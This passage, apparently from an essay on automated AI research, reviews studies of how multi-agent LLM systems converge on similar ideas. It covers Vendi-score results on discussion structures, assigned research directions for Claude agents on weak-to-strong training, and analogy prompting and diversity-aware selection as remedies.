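These ratings were based on the text of the papers, and the experiment gave reasons to distrust text-only review. In the experiment's last week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, where agents served as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers ran the code and checked the data, catching flaws that text-only review had missed. Báo Mới reports that such checks reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, though it isn't clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'.

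The agents also often retracted mistaken claims in public before publication. Times Higher Education quotes one that corrected its own headline result immediately rather than at the end of the project. Such corrections are the opposite of self-confirmation, and they matter more in a community because other agents may already be building on the claim. However, the laboratories themselves reported how much humans were involved, so people may have prompted some of these retractions.

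### Who talks to whom

A more controlled way to study interaction is to keep the model the same and change how the agents communicate. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, mostly using DeepSeek-V3. In each session, a group of agents discussed a topic and produced one proposal. Each arrangement had 50 separate sessions per topic.

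They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different proposals from how similar they are to each other. Two identical proposals score 1, two with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38, and two unrelated ones score 2.

Groups of agents playing early-career researchers scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The expert groups scored higher on quality, with 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the early-career groups. DeepSeek-V3 gave these quality scores and also wrote most of the proposals.

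Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to junior agents deferring to senior ones. But deference to a leader can't be the whole explanation, because groups with no roles or leader produced proposals about as similar as those from groups with a leader. And when all the agents spoke as equals, senior characters produced more variety than junior ones.

Groups in different sessions never saw one another's work, so a low score means that they reached similar proposals independently. If discussion only amplified chance early differences between the groups, their proposals would have diverged. It seems more likely that some kinds of discussion pull every group towards ideas the model already tends to produce. Within a session, the range of ideas widened over the rounds, while the group's overall direction stabilised.

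Adding agents made little difference to total variety. Chen and colleagues report that the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven. Multiplying by group size gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so the four extra agents increased total variety by about 6%.

Two arrangements limited communication. In one, all the agents wrote down ideas before reading anyone else's. This gave the most variety at the start, but the advantage was smaller later. In the other, the scaffold randomly divided the agents into new subgroups every round, and each agent saw only the messages from its own subgroups. Variety recovered midway through the discussion, and the agents kept criticizing one another's ideas for longer. Program search uses islands for the same kind of separation.

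These arrangements may not suit every model. With o1-mini, an older reasoning model, subgroups reduced variety, though that comparison also changed the characters the agents played. With GPT-5.1, the arrangements ranked in the same order as with DeepSeek-V3, but the proposals covered only a narrow range of ideas under every arrangement. Changing which agents communicate can't add ideas that the model hardly ever proposes.

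### Nine agents with different starting points

Assigning research directions to the agents is a more direct remedy. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods.

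Each agent in one team received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine received no directions. Agents in both teams could share findings on a forum and download one another's code.

To track variety, Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, and Wen and colleagues calculated the entropy across the team at each point. The entropy would be 3.17 bits if nine agents each worked on a different family, and 0.92 bits if six worked on one family and three on another. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions stayed varied, even though its agents could read everything the others had found.

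The directions also improved the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a final score of 0.97 with directions. Without them, it reports almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.69. The team with directions took five days and cost about $18,000.

There was only one team of each kind, so early luck could account for part of the difference. Both teams also had the forum, so the comparison can't show whether reading it caused the narrowing. An earlier test suggests that shared preferences may be enough to cause it. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any agent had run an experiment, the pool was already skewed towards self-training. More sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Agents that worked from this pool also made much slower progress, partly because many ideas that sounded good didn't work.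 A vague direction, by contrast, leaves an agent free to change its plan after a bad result.

More communication sometimes helps. In other development tests, agents did best when each had a full local copy of everyone's findings, and worse when they had to search a remote database, because they found only what they already knew to look for. Wen and colleagues didn't report how the local copies affected variety. But if agents start in different places, reading widely may help them combine results without all moving to the same method.

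The agents could submit unlimited solutions for scoring, so the 0.97 is an in-loop score. The best method scored 0.94 on maths tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks that the agents hadn't worked on. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but worsened results on coding. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the agents' method did not significantly improve results. These tests covered only two methods, so they don't show whether methods from the more varied team transfer better.

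### Borrowing from other models and other fields

Different companies' models have a lot in common, so mixing them adds only a little variety. In Tang and Yang's study, ideas from the same model were 0.550 apart on average, and ideas from two different models 0.570. A pool with equal shares from all five models would average about 0.566, only a third of the way from the same-model figure to the human figure of 0.599. Chen and colleagues tried groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The same kinds of group remained the most and least varied, so how the agents were organized still mattered when models were mixed.

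Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, found even more overlap. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for solutions to biomedical problems. The 150 solutions per problem had an average Vendi score of only 5.8. Telling the models to look in other fields raised the score to 8.3, but the models kept choosing the same few fields.

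Prompting by analogy worked better. The model first lists the objects in the problem and the relations between them, then finds a problem in another field with the same relations. A second call searches that field for a solution. For example, locating activity in the brain from sensors on the scalp resembles locating an earthquake, because in both cases waves travel from a hidden source through uneven material to sensors outside. So the model suggested an algorithm that seismologists use to compare arrival times from pairs of earthquakes.

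This raised the Vendi score to about 16. The share of solutions that a judge model considered novel rose from 2–9%, depending on which model generated them, to 50–69%. Human evaluators found the analogy-based solution more novel in 78% of comparisons with the prompt that only asked for other fields, and considered it a reasonable approach 67% of the time. Shen and colleagues also implemented solutions for four biomedical problems, which outperformed established methods on several measures. These four successes show that the method can produce useful ideas, but not how often it does. The models never read one another's answers in this study, so the method reduces the similarity that comes from shared preferences. Nobody has tested whether the extra variety would survive among agents that read and copy the most successful papers.

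A coordinator can also reduce overlap by choosing among ideas for the whole group. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, tested this with suggestions for 95 human researchers. A model writes several ideas for each person and scores how well they fit that person's skills and interests. The system then repeatedly picks the remaining idea with the highest value of

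fit − λ × similarity to the closest idea already chosen,

where λ sets the penalty for overlap. With λ = 0.1, an idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.71. One with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.74, so the system prefers it.

Compared with giving everyone their best-fitting idea, this lowered the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, and kept 99.9% of the fit. The system optimizes both measures directly, and the researchers did not carry out the ideas. Still, the small loss of fit suggests many people had a second choice about as good as their first. A similar rule could assign projects to agents before they start reading one another's work. This would take almost no work compared with running the experiments.
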